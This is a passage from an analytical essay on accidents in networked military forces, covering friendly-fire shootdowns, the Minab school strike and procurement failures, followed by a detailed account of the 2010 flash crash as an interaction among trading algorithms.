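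Kramer's main point is that better communications would not have solved most of these problems. Even perfect information about where every unit was would not have told the operators how each one worked. They could have called anyone in the task force, but they didn't yet know which of their activities affected each other, so they wouldn't have known what to ask. For example, the tower had no reason to ask about warm-up times until a drone failed to leave on schedule.

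*Safety management within Task Force Uruzgan* draws on 20 interviews, 13 with members of the drone unit and seven with people in units it worked with. Moorkamp, who led the research, found similar effects in other units of the task force, which makes it less likely that the findings arose only because the drone unit was unusually badly prepared. Kramer acknowledges that there were few incidents, largely because the operators improvised.

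The case also offers some evidence for networks. Moorkamp and Lauche quote a forward air controller who was firing artillery when he or she suddenly heard a helicopter nearby. The controller said that after two months people simply accepted that this happened. A shared map showing the helicopter could have helped. Delta's Mission Control module provides something close to this. It lets headquarters assign zones and drone routes and coordinate them with air defence, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). A network can therefore remove a dangerous interaction that people already know about, even if it does little to reveal unknown ones.

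### Whether networked forces are loosely coupled

Supporters of networked warfare often reach the opposite conclusion from critics who draw on Perrow. Simon Atkinson and James Moffat, whom Kramer quotes, call networked forces "loosely coupled" because local units are free to decide how to carry out the commander's intent. Units can see when another is in trouble and help without waiting for orders. The American general Stanley McChrystal also reported success from sharing information widely across a special operations task force. An accurate map of friendly positions should also prevent some fratricide, as early advocates promised.

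Kramer and Bart van Bezooijen disagreed in a 2014 article. Armies adopt networks to react faster, and they do so by removing slack in time, which tightens the coupling. This produces Perrow's dilemma between local discretion and central control. In *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (2013), Colonel Hugh Shoults of the US Army recommends that commanders use the same two ratings to choose between detailed orders and local initiative. That works for an operation that clearly needs one or the other, but a complex and tightly coupled network needs both.

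Van Bezooijen and Kramer concluded that decentralized command can work in a network only if the links between its modules are weak. This means putting units that depend heavily on each other, such as a drone crew, its air controller and the artillery it supports, into the same group. Kramer notes that a task force of 49 fully connected units has 1,176 links, whereas one with four units has six. This exaggerates the benefit if the four are really groups made up of the original 49. Three groups of 12 and one of 13 would have 276 links inside them and six between them, for a total of 282, which is still less than a quarter of 1,176. Most of those links are between people who work together every day. But each group needs its own drones and specialists, so the network loses some of the efficiency that made it attractive.

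This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "loosely coupled". Atkinson and Moffat use the term for units that are free to choose their actions, while Perrow uses it for systems with enough slack to stop a failure from spreading. A unit can have complete freedom to attack and still receive a false track two seconds after someone posts it.

How tightly a network is coupled can also depend on the type of failure. In the attack that Méheut and Konovalova watched on Delta, the first drone missed a Russian soldier, and an officer sent the location and video to two other units so they could try. The network is loosely coupled for a missed shot because other units can easily substitute for the first. But if the first unit had mistaken a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian, the same handoff would have made the error more dangerous by sending two more teams after him.

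Experiments could settle much of the rest. Perrow proposed war games with broken communications, missing commanders and false information planted by hackers. Testers could insert a false track at each of the eight steps and measure how long it takes to reach a weapon, how many units act on it, and how long people take to find and cancel it. If people usually cancel it before it reaches a weapon, and units can keep working when the shared map or GPS fails, Atkinson and Moffat are right in Perrow's sense as well as their own. If false tracks usually reach a weapon first, van Bezooijen and Kramer are right. The results would probably vary with tempo, so testers should repeat the experiment at the speed the network would reach in a major battle.

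## Accidents that the network explains and the single weapon does not

An analyst who widens the system boundary from one weapon to a whole network will find more causes of an accident because there is more to search. A longer list of causes is therefore weak evidence for using the wider boundary. A cause outside the weapon is stronger evidence if investigators who looked only at the weapon and its crew would probably have missed it, and if the accident would probably not have happened without it.

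Five attacks on the wrong target provide a test of whether the network explains accidents that the single weapon does not. As far as anyone has established, people decided to attack in all five, so the cases are evidence about networks, not about autonomous weapons.

| Accident | Who decided to attack | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|
| US Army helicopters over Iraq, 1994 | Fighter pilots | Electronic identification of aircraft |
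| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Captain of the USS *Vincennes* | Tracking aircraft and sharing track numbers between ships |
| US Navy jet over the Red Sea, 2024 | Captain of the USS *Gettysburg* | Tracking aircraft |
| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Officers using a list prepared in advance | Disputed |
| US Air Force jets over Kuwait, 2026 | Reportedly a Kuwaiti pilot | Unknown |

### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

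On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board.

Investigators who looked only at the fighters would have found a convincing cause: the pilots misidentified the helicopters. The pilots queried the helicopters electronically, got no lasting friendly reply, and flew past to identify them by sight. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Soviet-built attack helicopters that Iraq flew, partly because external fuel tanks changed the Black Hawks' outline. The wingman never clearly confirmed the identification. Investigators would naturally have recommended training pilots to recognize helicopters better.

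A boundary around the network includes several more causes. The Army crews did not know that aircraft had to use different identification codes inside and outside the zone. The F-15s had jam-resistant radios that the helicopters lacked, and the helicopters had stayed on the frequency for flights outside the zone. The crew of an American AWACS radar plane was controlling both pairs of aircraft and had spoken to the helicopters earlier, but nobody warned the fighters about them. The fighter pilots also believed they were the first aircraft in the zone that morning, because the rules required fighters to sweep it before anyone else entered. In practice, Army helicopters often went in earlier.

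Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organizations, attributed the shootdown in *Friendly Fire* (2000) to "practical drift", the gradual separation of everyday practice from written rules. Each unit adapted the rules sensibly to its own work while assuming that the others still followed them. The Army and the Air Force seldom needed each other, so the mismatch between their practices did no harm for a long time. Once the fighters' radar picked up the helicopters, the people involved had about eight minutes to discover the mismatch before the shootdown.

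This complicates the rating for coupling. On most days, an analyst watching the operation would have been right to call the two services loosely coupled. But the slack disappeared when their units met, as it did when the two ships approached each other.

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson reanalyzed the accident by asking which controls should have kept the aircraft apart and why each one failed. She found that nobody on the radar plane clearly had the job of keeping the helicopters and the fighters apart, because one controller handled aircraft on their way to the zone, another handled aircraft inside it, and the helicopters stayed with the first controller after they entered the zone. When the helicopters flew behind mountains and their radar track faded, another officer put an arrow on a supervisor's screen to draw attention to the track. The supervisor did not respond, and the arrow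 vanished automatically after a minute.

The pilots' mistake still matters in both analyses, because the helicopters would not have been shot down if the pilots had identified them correctly. But the pilots probably would not have made that mistake if the Army crews had known the right code or the controllers had mentioned the helicopters. The Black Hawk shootdown meets both conditions for preferring the wider boundary, even though it involved little automation.

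### A track number shared between two ships

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending toward them. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that the official inquiry found the ship's Aegis combat system had supplied correct data, which showed the airliner climbing.

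Investigators who examined only this ship could blame the crew or the display. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, had argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. The ship had none, so operators in combat had to subtract readings taken at different times themselves.

Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed a different sequence, which depends on a second ship. The *Vincennes* was tracking the airliner as 4474, and a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, was tracking it as 4131. The ships were sharing data. The Aegis computer changed the airliner's number to 4131, and 4474 soon belonged to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Someone on the *Vincennes* then asked for an update on 4474, still thinking it was the airliner, and the answer would have described the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

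If Dotterway is right, the accident is close to Perrow's idea of a system accident. Two ships need a common number for an aircraft they are both watching, and reusing a spare number is reasonable. The danger came from combining these practices with a question asked from memory. Nobody could find that danger by testing one ship with no partner on the data link.

Ding argues, though, that the software should at least have alerted operators when it renumbered a track, a change that could be made on a single ship. A wide boundary may be necessary to find a hazard even when a small change to one weapon would remove it.

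The reconstruction remains uncertain. Some investigators think the crew misread the airliner's falling range as falling altitude, which would place the cause aboard the *Vincennes* rather than in the network. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, also tracked the airliner and judged it no threat. The shared network can explain how false information reached the *Vincennes*, but not, on its own, why the crew believed it.

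### The cruiser *Gettysburg*

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two F/A-18s over the Red Sea. The jets came from the *Harry S. Truman*, the aircraft carrier in the cruiser's own strike group. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, the cruiser's crew believed the jets were anti-ship cruise missiles. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected safely, and the other narrowly missed the second jet.

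The US Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later, which found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". That finding concerns one ship, but the Navy's statement, quoted by Janes, also lists three contributing factors: too few opportunities for the cruiser to train with the rest of the strike group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, where people did not challenge the mistake strongly enough. Only the last factor is wholly inside the ship. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

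The timing is also easier to explain at the level of the strike group. The group had been in the Red Sea for about a week and had just carried out its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships there. A strike puts friendly jets in the air just when the ships have the most reason to expect missiles in return. The carrier's staff could know when their jets were flying, and the cruiser's crew could know what a missile looked like on their screens, but safety depended on combining what they knew.

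The cruiser and the carrier were already in the same group, which is a reason for caution about van Bezooijen and Kramer's remedy of grouping interdependent units. Grouping units on an organization chart does little if they haven't trained together.

The network helps explain the shootdown, but that does not make the shootdown a system accident in Perrow's sense, because commanders could have anticipated that a crew with too little joint training might misidentify its own side's aircraft. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that in January 2025, well before the Navy published its findings, the outlet had examined the strain on crews who track and identify aircraft in ships' combat information centers. The *Gettysburg* case is better evidence for choosing a wide boundary than for the claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have accidents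 nobody could anticipate.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Twenty-five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports that at least 175 people were killed, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to a CNN story carried by KEYT.

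The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no country in the war other than the United States is known to operate. Video also shows a Tomahawk striking the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard on the same day. News outlets report that a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible.

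There is still no public official account of why it happened. Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and the senators demanded them in July. An official told CNN that the delay was for further investigation, because the failures went back years. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November. The details of the cause therefore come from unnamed officials and leaks, and the full report could change them.

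An examination of the weapon alone may find almost nothing wrong. The missiles apparently flew to the coordinates that planners had given them. Certifying the Tomahawk as accurate and reliable would have been correct, but it would not have protected the children.

The reported causes lie in how people collected, stored and checked intelligence. The school had once been part of the military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still marked it that way. In 2019 an analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. In a separate letter, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target." The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab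 school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN of repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. According to the senators' letter, people allegedly ignored such warnings for "expediency".

Sources disagree about how much artificial intelligence contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts and reviewers. They say planners would have chosen the compound in advance from a list compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role unclear, but also describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.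 Newsweek reports that officials blame over-reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, whose Maven software helped run the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People could have entered the wrong label years earlier, and software could then have carried it quickly into a strike plan that officers trusted too much. Palantir's program would then have worked as designed, but reliance on it would still have contributed to the strike. The accounts do conflict over whether software proposed the school as a target or only processed a choice people had already made. Probably only the unreleased report or the records behind it can settle that.

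Albergotti writes that reviewers made a final check of targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly requested a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. That comparison might well have caught the school's new walls and separate entrance, but someone had to notice a problem before requesting it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, which would not require a reviewer to notice a problem first.

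The Minab strike fits the network boundary well but fits Perrow's theory poorly. The complex systems in Perrow's theory have hidden connections, but the problem here was a missing connection between two databases. There was also plenty of time, since more than six years passed between the analyst's note and the strike, and the last stage of planning took weeks. A stale entry in a target list is also an entirely foreseeable failure. On the reported facts, this looks like a component failure accident in a loosely coupled process, with slack that nobody used.

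A higher tempo could still have mattered at the end. If 99.5 percent of the entries on a target list are correct, planners who carry out 1,000 strikes in a day should expect about five wrong targets before anyone has time to learn from the first mistake.

### Three fighters over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) stated that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire.

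Early rumours blamed a missile battery on the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three aircraft, citing three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ could not independently confirm this, but its article *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* describes the damage to one of the aircraft as consistent with it. The Journal's report does not contradict the official statement, because a country's "air defences" include fighters as well as ground-based missiles.

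Investigators of the Kuwaiti jet would start with its identification equipment. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and that nobody has explained why these did not prevent the attack. IFF codes change over time, so the two air forces may have been using different ones. That would be a failure of the link between allies, like the Black Hawks' wrong code, and inspectors could find no fault in either aircraft.

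Other explanations would not need a network. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s triple friendly fire shootdown gets stranger by the day* finds it highly improbable that a pilot would misidentify three aircraft in a row at close range. It also discusses whether the pilot attacked an ally deliberately, but finds this hard to believe. Janes reports that Iranian pilots have claimed their low-level raid on an American camp confused the Kuwaitis, but the pilots had an obvious interest in taking credit.

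No public inquiry has established the cause, so the Kuwait incident is not yet evidence for or against the network boundary. It does bear on Scharre's argument that people, unlike automated weapons, can stop after the first mistake. If one pilot did shoot down three friendly jets in a single encounter, human control did not provide that protection, at least not quickly enough.

An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. The pilot ejected and survived. In a preliminary assessment quoted by Slayton (2026) in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, Central Command attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The investigation was continuing, and it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet.

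### Causes in the history of the software

An analyst can also extend the system boundary back in time to include software development. Ding argues that normal accident theory and high reliability theory both focus on what armed forces do with software after they receive it, and so overlook the earlier years when officials and contractors decide what it will be like. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of safety-related decisions came at the concept stage.

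He mainly criticizes the "waterfall" model of development, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and its future users test it near the end. By then a confusing display is expensive to change, and a hazard that depends on how soldiers really work may have gone unnoticed. Even when users report a problem, the contract and the design make it hard to fix.

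Aegis followed this model. Jaffe recalled that the contractor, RCA, sent the Navy a requirements document, and Navy officers then came for one meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official inquiry into the *Vincennes* mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentioned RCA. Ding thinks this is typical, because military operators usually run such inquiries and would rather not implicate senior procurement officials.

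He finds the same pattern in the Patriot fratricides and in the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's touch-screen controls let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who controlled which propeller. The commander had grown used to running the system in a backup mode that removed safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of its automated functions. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

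Ding's clearest example involves a single weapon. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The battery's software lost precision when the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would leave the computer on that long. To explain this accident, an analyst needs a longer history that includes the contractor, but not a wider network.

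The account only partly explains the other cases. It fits the Black Hawks' radios, since the services had equipped their aircraft differently, but not the identification code, which the Army crews could have used if someone had told them about it. In the Minab case, The Decoder mentions a delayed transition between two intelligence databases, so procurement may have contributed there too, but it would not explain why people reportedly ignored warnings they received.

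Ding accepts that his explanation and Perrow's can overlap, and suggests that poor development may be why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. This seems more persuasive than treating his theory as a replacement for Perrow's. Perrow's theory describes how the *Vincennes* accident unfolded, because the renumbered track was an interaction between ships. Ding's explains why the hazard was still there, since better development might have produced an alert that made the renumbering harmless.

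Ding uses the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 to show that a different method can work. The US Air Force scheduled flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the tool began to fail because there were too many flights, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights in the operation. Still, success with a scheduling program is limited evidence about software that guides missiles. This was one mission of 17 days, and Ding acknowledges that an error would have had different consequences from those in his other cases. An aircraft might have taken off without refuelling support and had to land in a country that would not accept its passengers.

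### Networks that had no accident

Ding's comparison with Kabul is unusual because most studies in this literature cover only accidents. He chose the *Vincennes*, Patriot and *McCain* cases because other scholars had used them to illustrate the two older theories. This is a fair way to compare explanations of the same events, but it cannot show how often waterfall development leads to an accident, particularly since the Pentagon has typically used that model. The same limitation applies when scholars attribute accidents to the network.

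Suppose that 1,000 joint operations produce ten fratricides, and that in nine of the ten the units had incompatible radios. Whether the radios help explain the fratricides depends on how common incompatible radios were in all 1,000 operations, including the 990 that nobody investigated.

| | 900 operations had incompatible radios | 300 operations had incompatible radios |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate with incompatible radios | 9 in 900, or 1 percent | 9 in 300, or 3 percent |
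| Accident rate with compatible radios | 1 in 100, or 1 percent | 1 in 700, or 0.14 percent |

Nine accidents in 900 operations with incompatible radios and one in the other 100 would mean that the accident rate was the same with or without them. Nine accidents in 300 such operations and one in the other 700 would mean that the rate was 21 times higher with incompatible radios. The ten accident reports would be identical in either case.

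Counting the uneventful operations solves only part of the problem, because investigators also look much harder after a disaster. They interview everyone, replay the recordings and trace each message, so they are bound to find missed handovers and broken rules. An ordinary day might contain just as many, but nobody investigates it as closely. This objection applies especially to practical drift, since people in nearly every large organization depart from the written rules, usually without fatal results.

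Evidence collected before an accident avoids some of the bias. Three weeks after the *Vincennes* shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, published criticism of how the Navy had tested Aegis. Its auditors had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so they could not have shaped their questions to fit the disaster. They found, among other problems, that the Navy had tested Aegis on land without firing real missiles. They also examined five other systems, so Aegis can at least be compared with them.

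The other cases also have natural comparisons. Helicopters and fighters had shared the sky over northern Iraq for about three years before the Black Hawks were lost. American warships had been shooting down Houthi drones and missiles for more than a year before the *Gettysburg* hit a friendly jet. Researchers could pick nights when another ship had friendly aircraft and possible missiles on its screens and fired only at the missiles, then examine those nights as thoroughly as the Navy examined the *Gettysburg*. The case for the network explanation would be much stronger if those crews had trained more with their strike groups than the *Gettysburg*'s crew had. If they had trained just as little, investigators would have to look again at what was different aboard the *Gettysburg*.

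## The 2010 flash crash as an accident among competing algorithms

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent in under five minutes and soon recovered most of the loss, although no news explained either movement. People who warn of flash wars often cite this "flash crash" because the trading programs involved belonged to rival firms and reacted to one another within seconds. The crash is unusually well documented because exchanges record the time of every trade, but researchers still disagree about its causes.

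### The market where it began

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for every point the index rises and loses $50 for every point it falls, and the reverse is true for the seller. With the index near 1,100, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares.

All E-minis trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where a computer keeps an order book, the list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. A large sale uses up the offers to buy at the highest price, then those at the next price down. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) put the average number of contracts waiting at the best price at roughly 500, so a sale of 600 would push the price down by at least one step, a quarter of a point. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving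 the price much.

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 E-mini accounts by how they traded. Sixteen belonged to high-frequency traders, who bought and sold all day, held little at any moment and accounted for about a third of the trading. Nearly 200 slower market makers did much the same on a smaller scale. Fundamental traders, such as large investment funds, traded to change what they owned. Other traders practised arbitrage, buying something where it was cheap and selling it where it was expensive. They might buy E-minis in Chicago while selling SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades on the stock exchanges.

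### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The standard account is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. All times here are Eastern.

Investors were already nervous that day. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, mentions the Greek debt crisis and the violence in Athens the day before. Prices had been falling for hours, and there were fewer offers to buy than usual.

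At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program set to sell 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders bought many of the early contracts, as did fundamental buyers and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs sold SPY or individual shares at the same time, which spread the selling from the Chicago futures market to the stock market.

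The steep fall began at about 2:41. High-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts, more than they liked to hold, and they sold about 2,000 of them in the next three minutes. Many of their trades were with each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the market's total, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) call this the "hot potato" effect in an earlier version of the same study.

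By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The fund company's program had been selling an average of about 2,700 contracts a minute, so it could have used up those offers by itself in less than half a minute.

At that moment, an exchange safeguard called Stop Logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next order. Stop Logic pauses the market if such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, and the exchange then set a new price by auction. The E-mini had fallen to 1,056. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

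Many individual shares kept falling. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, reached its low at 2:47. Stop orders from ordinary investors were now selling shares that hardly anyone was offering to buy. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices far from market value that market makers posted only because they were required to quote. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

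Most shares had largely recovered by 3:00, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its price before the drop.

### Why volume was a misleading signal

A large seller often uses trading volume to judge how much the market can absorb, because many trades usually mean many buyers. But volume also includes trades between traders who want to resell what they just bought. Suppose a fund sells 100 contracts to one high-frequency trader, who sells them to another, who sells them to a third. Volume is 300, but the fund has sold only 100 contracts, and the trader who now holds them also wants to sell.

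In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle (2014) describes the resulting feedback loop. The program's sales gave high-frequency traders more contracts to pass around, which raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. (How far such a loop can grow depends on its loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance has grown or shrunk after one full round of action and reaction.)

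Figures from Kirilenko and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how important trading volume was. Over the previous three days, the market had averaged about 2.4 million contracts per 405-minute session.

Average volume: 2,400,000 ÷ 405 ≈ 5,900 contracts a minute

Program's sales at that volume: 0.09 × 5,900 ≈ 530 contracts a minute, or about 6,900 in 13 minutes

Actual sales from 2:32 to 2:45: about 35,000 contracts

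The program therefore sold about five times as fast as it would have on an average day. Frightened investors and bargain hunters also added to the volume, so the feedback loop cannot explain all of the difference. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume.

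The program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while prices were rising, at more than twice its average pace during the fall. Fast selling was therefore not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present, so any explanation of the crash also has to account for why buyers disappeared.

### How high-frequency traders made it worse

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, an obvious suspect in the crash, behaved much as they had on the previous three days. The statistical relationship between price changes and their trades hardly changed as prices fell. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. During the decline, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought, far more than the high-frequency traders were willing to hold.

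The 2011 version concludes that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two versions are compatible, since ordinary behaviour can do more harm in unusual conditions. When a price was about to fall, high-frequency traders usually sold quickly to the last buyers at the old price. They accounted for about 55 percent of the selling that took up existing offers to buy just before a price fell, compared with 34 percent at other times. Such selling costs slower traders a little on a quiet day, but it probably sped up the fall when few buyers were left. The slower market makers did change their behaviour during the crash, and some did not trade that day.

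The joint report drew partly on an early version of this study, and Kirilenko had worked for the CFTC, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) provide better support in *The Flash Crash*. They examined the full order book, including orders that never led to a trade, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They also compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar stress and the Chicago exchange handled a record number of messages, but no flash crash occurred. Heavy electronic traffic alone therefore cannot explain the crash.

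### Broken links between markets

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer a different explanation for the missing buyers. Arbitrage normally lets a seller in one market reach buyers in all of them. If it stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in that market. Yueshen's summary in INSEAD Knowledge, *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, reports that prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. At the widest gap, a trader could have bought E-minis and sold SPY at a price over 1 percent higher. Arbitrageurs would normally close such a large gap almost immediately.

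Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Arbitrageurs may have withdrawn because prices were becoming unreliable, in which case the broken links were partly a symptom of the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that other traders, probably including many arbitrageurs, bought most of the contracts that fundamental buyers did not want, so arbitrage was still working for at least part of the fall. The same links that brought buyers to the E-mini also spread its fall to shares.

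Fragmentation, the division of trading among venues, could also help explain why some securities did much worse than others. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of fragmentation were important in explaining the extreme price movements.

Late data may have contributed to the confusion. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades began arriving late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew. When it reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling these reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, or the reports may have been late because trading was so fast. The timing of the labels casts some doubt on whether the five-second pause caused the recovery, because the two came close together.

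### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the American government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader from Hounslow in west London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao had modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The program kept moving the orders to keep them at least three or four steps from the best price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to reach them. The orders made it look as if heavy selling was coming, which could lower the price and let Sarao buy cheaply.

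According to the criminal complaint, quoted by the legal blog BrokeAndBroker, the program ran continuously from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. on the day of the crash. Its orders grew to 3,600 contracts, worth nearly $200 million, and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. Sarao made about $879,000 that day.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In a civil settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, and faced more than $38 million in penalties. In 2020 he was sentenced to a year of home detention instead of prison because he had helped the government identify other market cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

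None of this establishes that Sarao caused the crash. His criminal plea, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, concerned deceiving other traders for gains of at least $12.8 million. In the civil settlement, he admitted the CFTC's allegations, including that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. But defendants have many reasons to settle, and no trial tested that allegation.

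The timing does not fit the government's theory well. Sarao cancelled the large orders at 2:40:12, about a minute before the steep fall. If they had been holding the price down, cancelling them should have helped it recover. However, Sarao kept placing smaller spoof orders until 2:45, and the large orders could already have driven buyers away. Sarao also used the program on more than 400 trading days over five years, and a crash like this happened on only one of them.

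Sarao placed his spoof orders far from the best price, and Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between orders that far away and later price changes. They consider it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash, but they cannot rule out that some programs stopped buying in response to the distant orders. Sarao was probably a minor contributor at most.

### Programs that worked and a market that failed

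If the joint report is broadly right, most of the programs did what their owners wanted.

| Program or order | Its purpose | Its effect on the market |
|---|---|---|
| The fund company's selling program | Sell at 9 percent of volume | Sold faster as contracts changed hands more often |
| High-frequency trading programs | Trade often and hold little | Raised volume without adding lasting buyers |
| Arbitrage programs | Profit from price differences | Spread the fall from futures to shares |
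| Investors' stop orders | Limit losses | Sold when there were few buyers |
| Stub quotes | Meet a duty to quote a price | Allowed trades at one cent |

If the system boundary is drawn around one firm, there is little to investigate beyond that firm's losses. The fund company's loss was the most obvious, and INSEAD Knowledge estimates that poor prices cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million. The fall in prices was itself an accident if the boundary is drawn around the whole market, where many prices temporarily became meaningless.

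A careful reviewer of the fund company's program could have asked why it had no price limit when it was selling $4.1 billion of futures. Adding one might have prevented much of the harm. But the reviewer could not have found the feedback loop in that program's code, because the loop also depended on how other firms' programs would respond. Those firms keep their programs secret, and Aldrich and colleagues note that analysts could not see them even after the crash.

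The trading involved was also fairly ordinary. Nautilus says that Waddell & Reed had made similar trades for decades, and the high-frequency traders were following their usual pattern. The crash therefore fits Perrow's definition of a system accident better than the *Gettysburg* shootdown or the Minab strike, though the doubts about its cause make this classification uncertain too.

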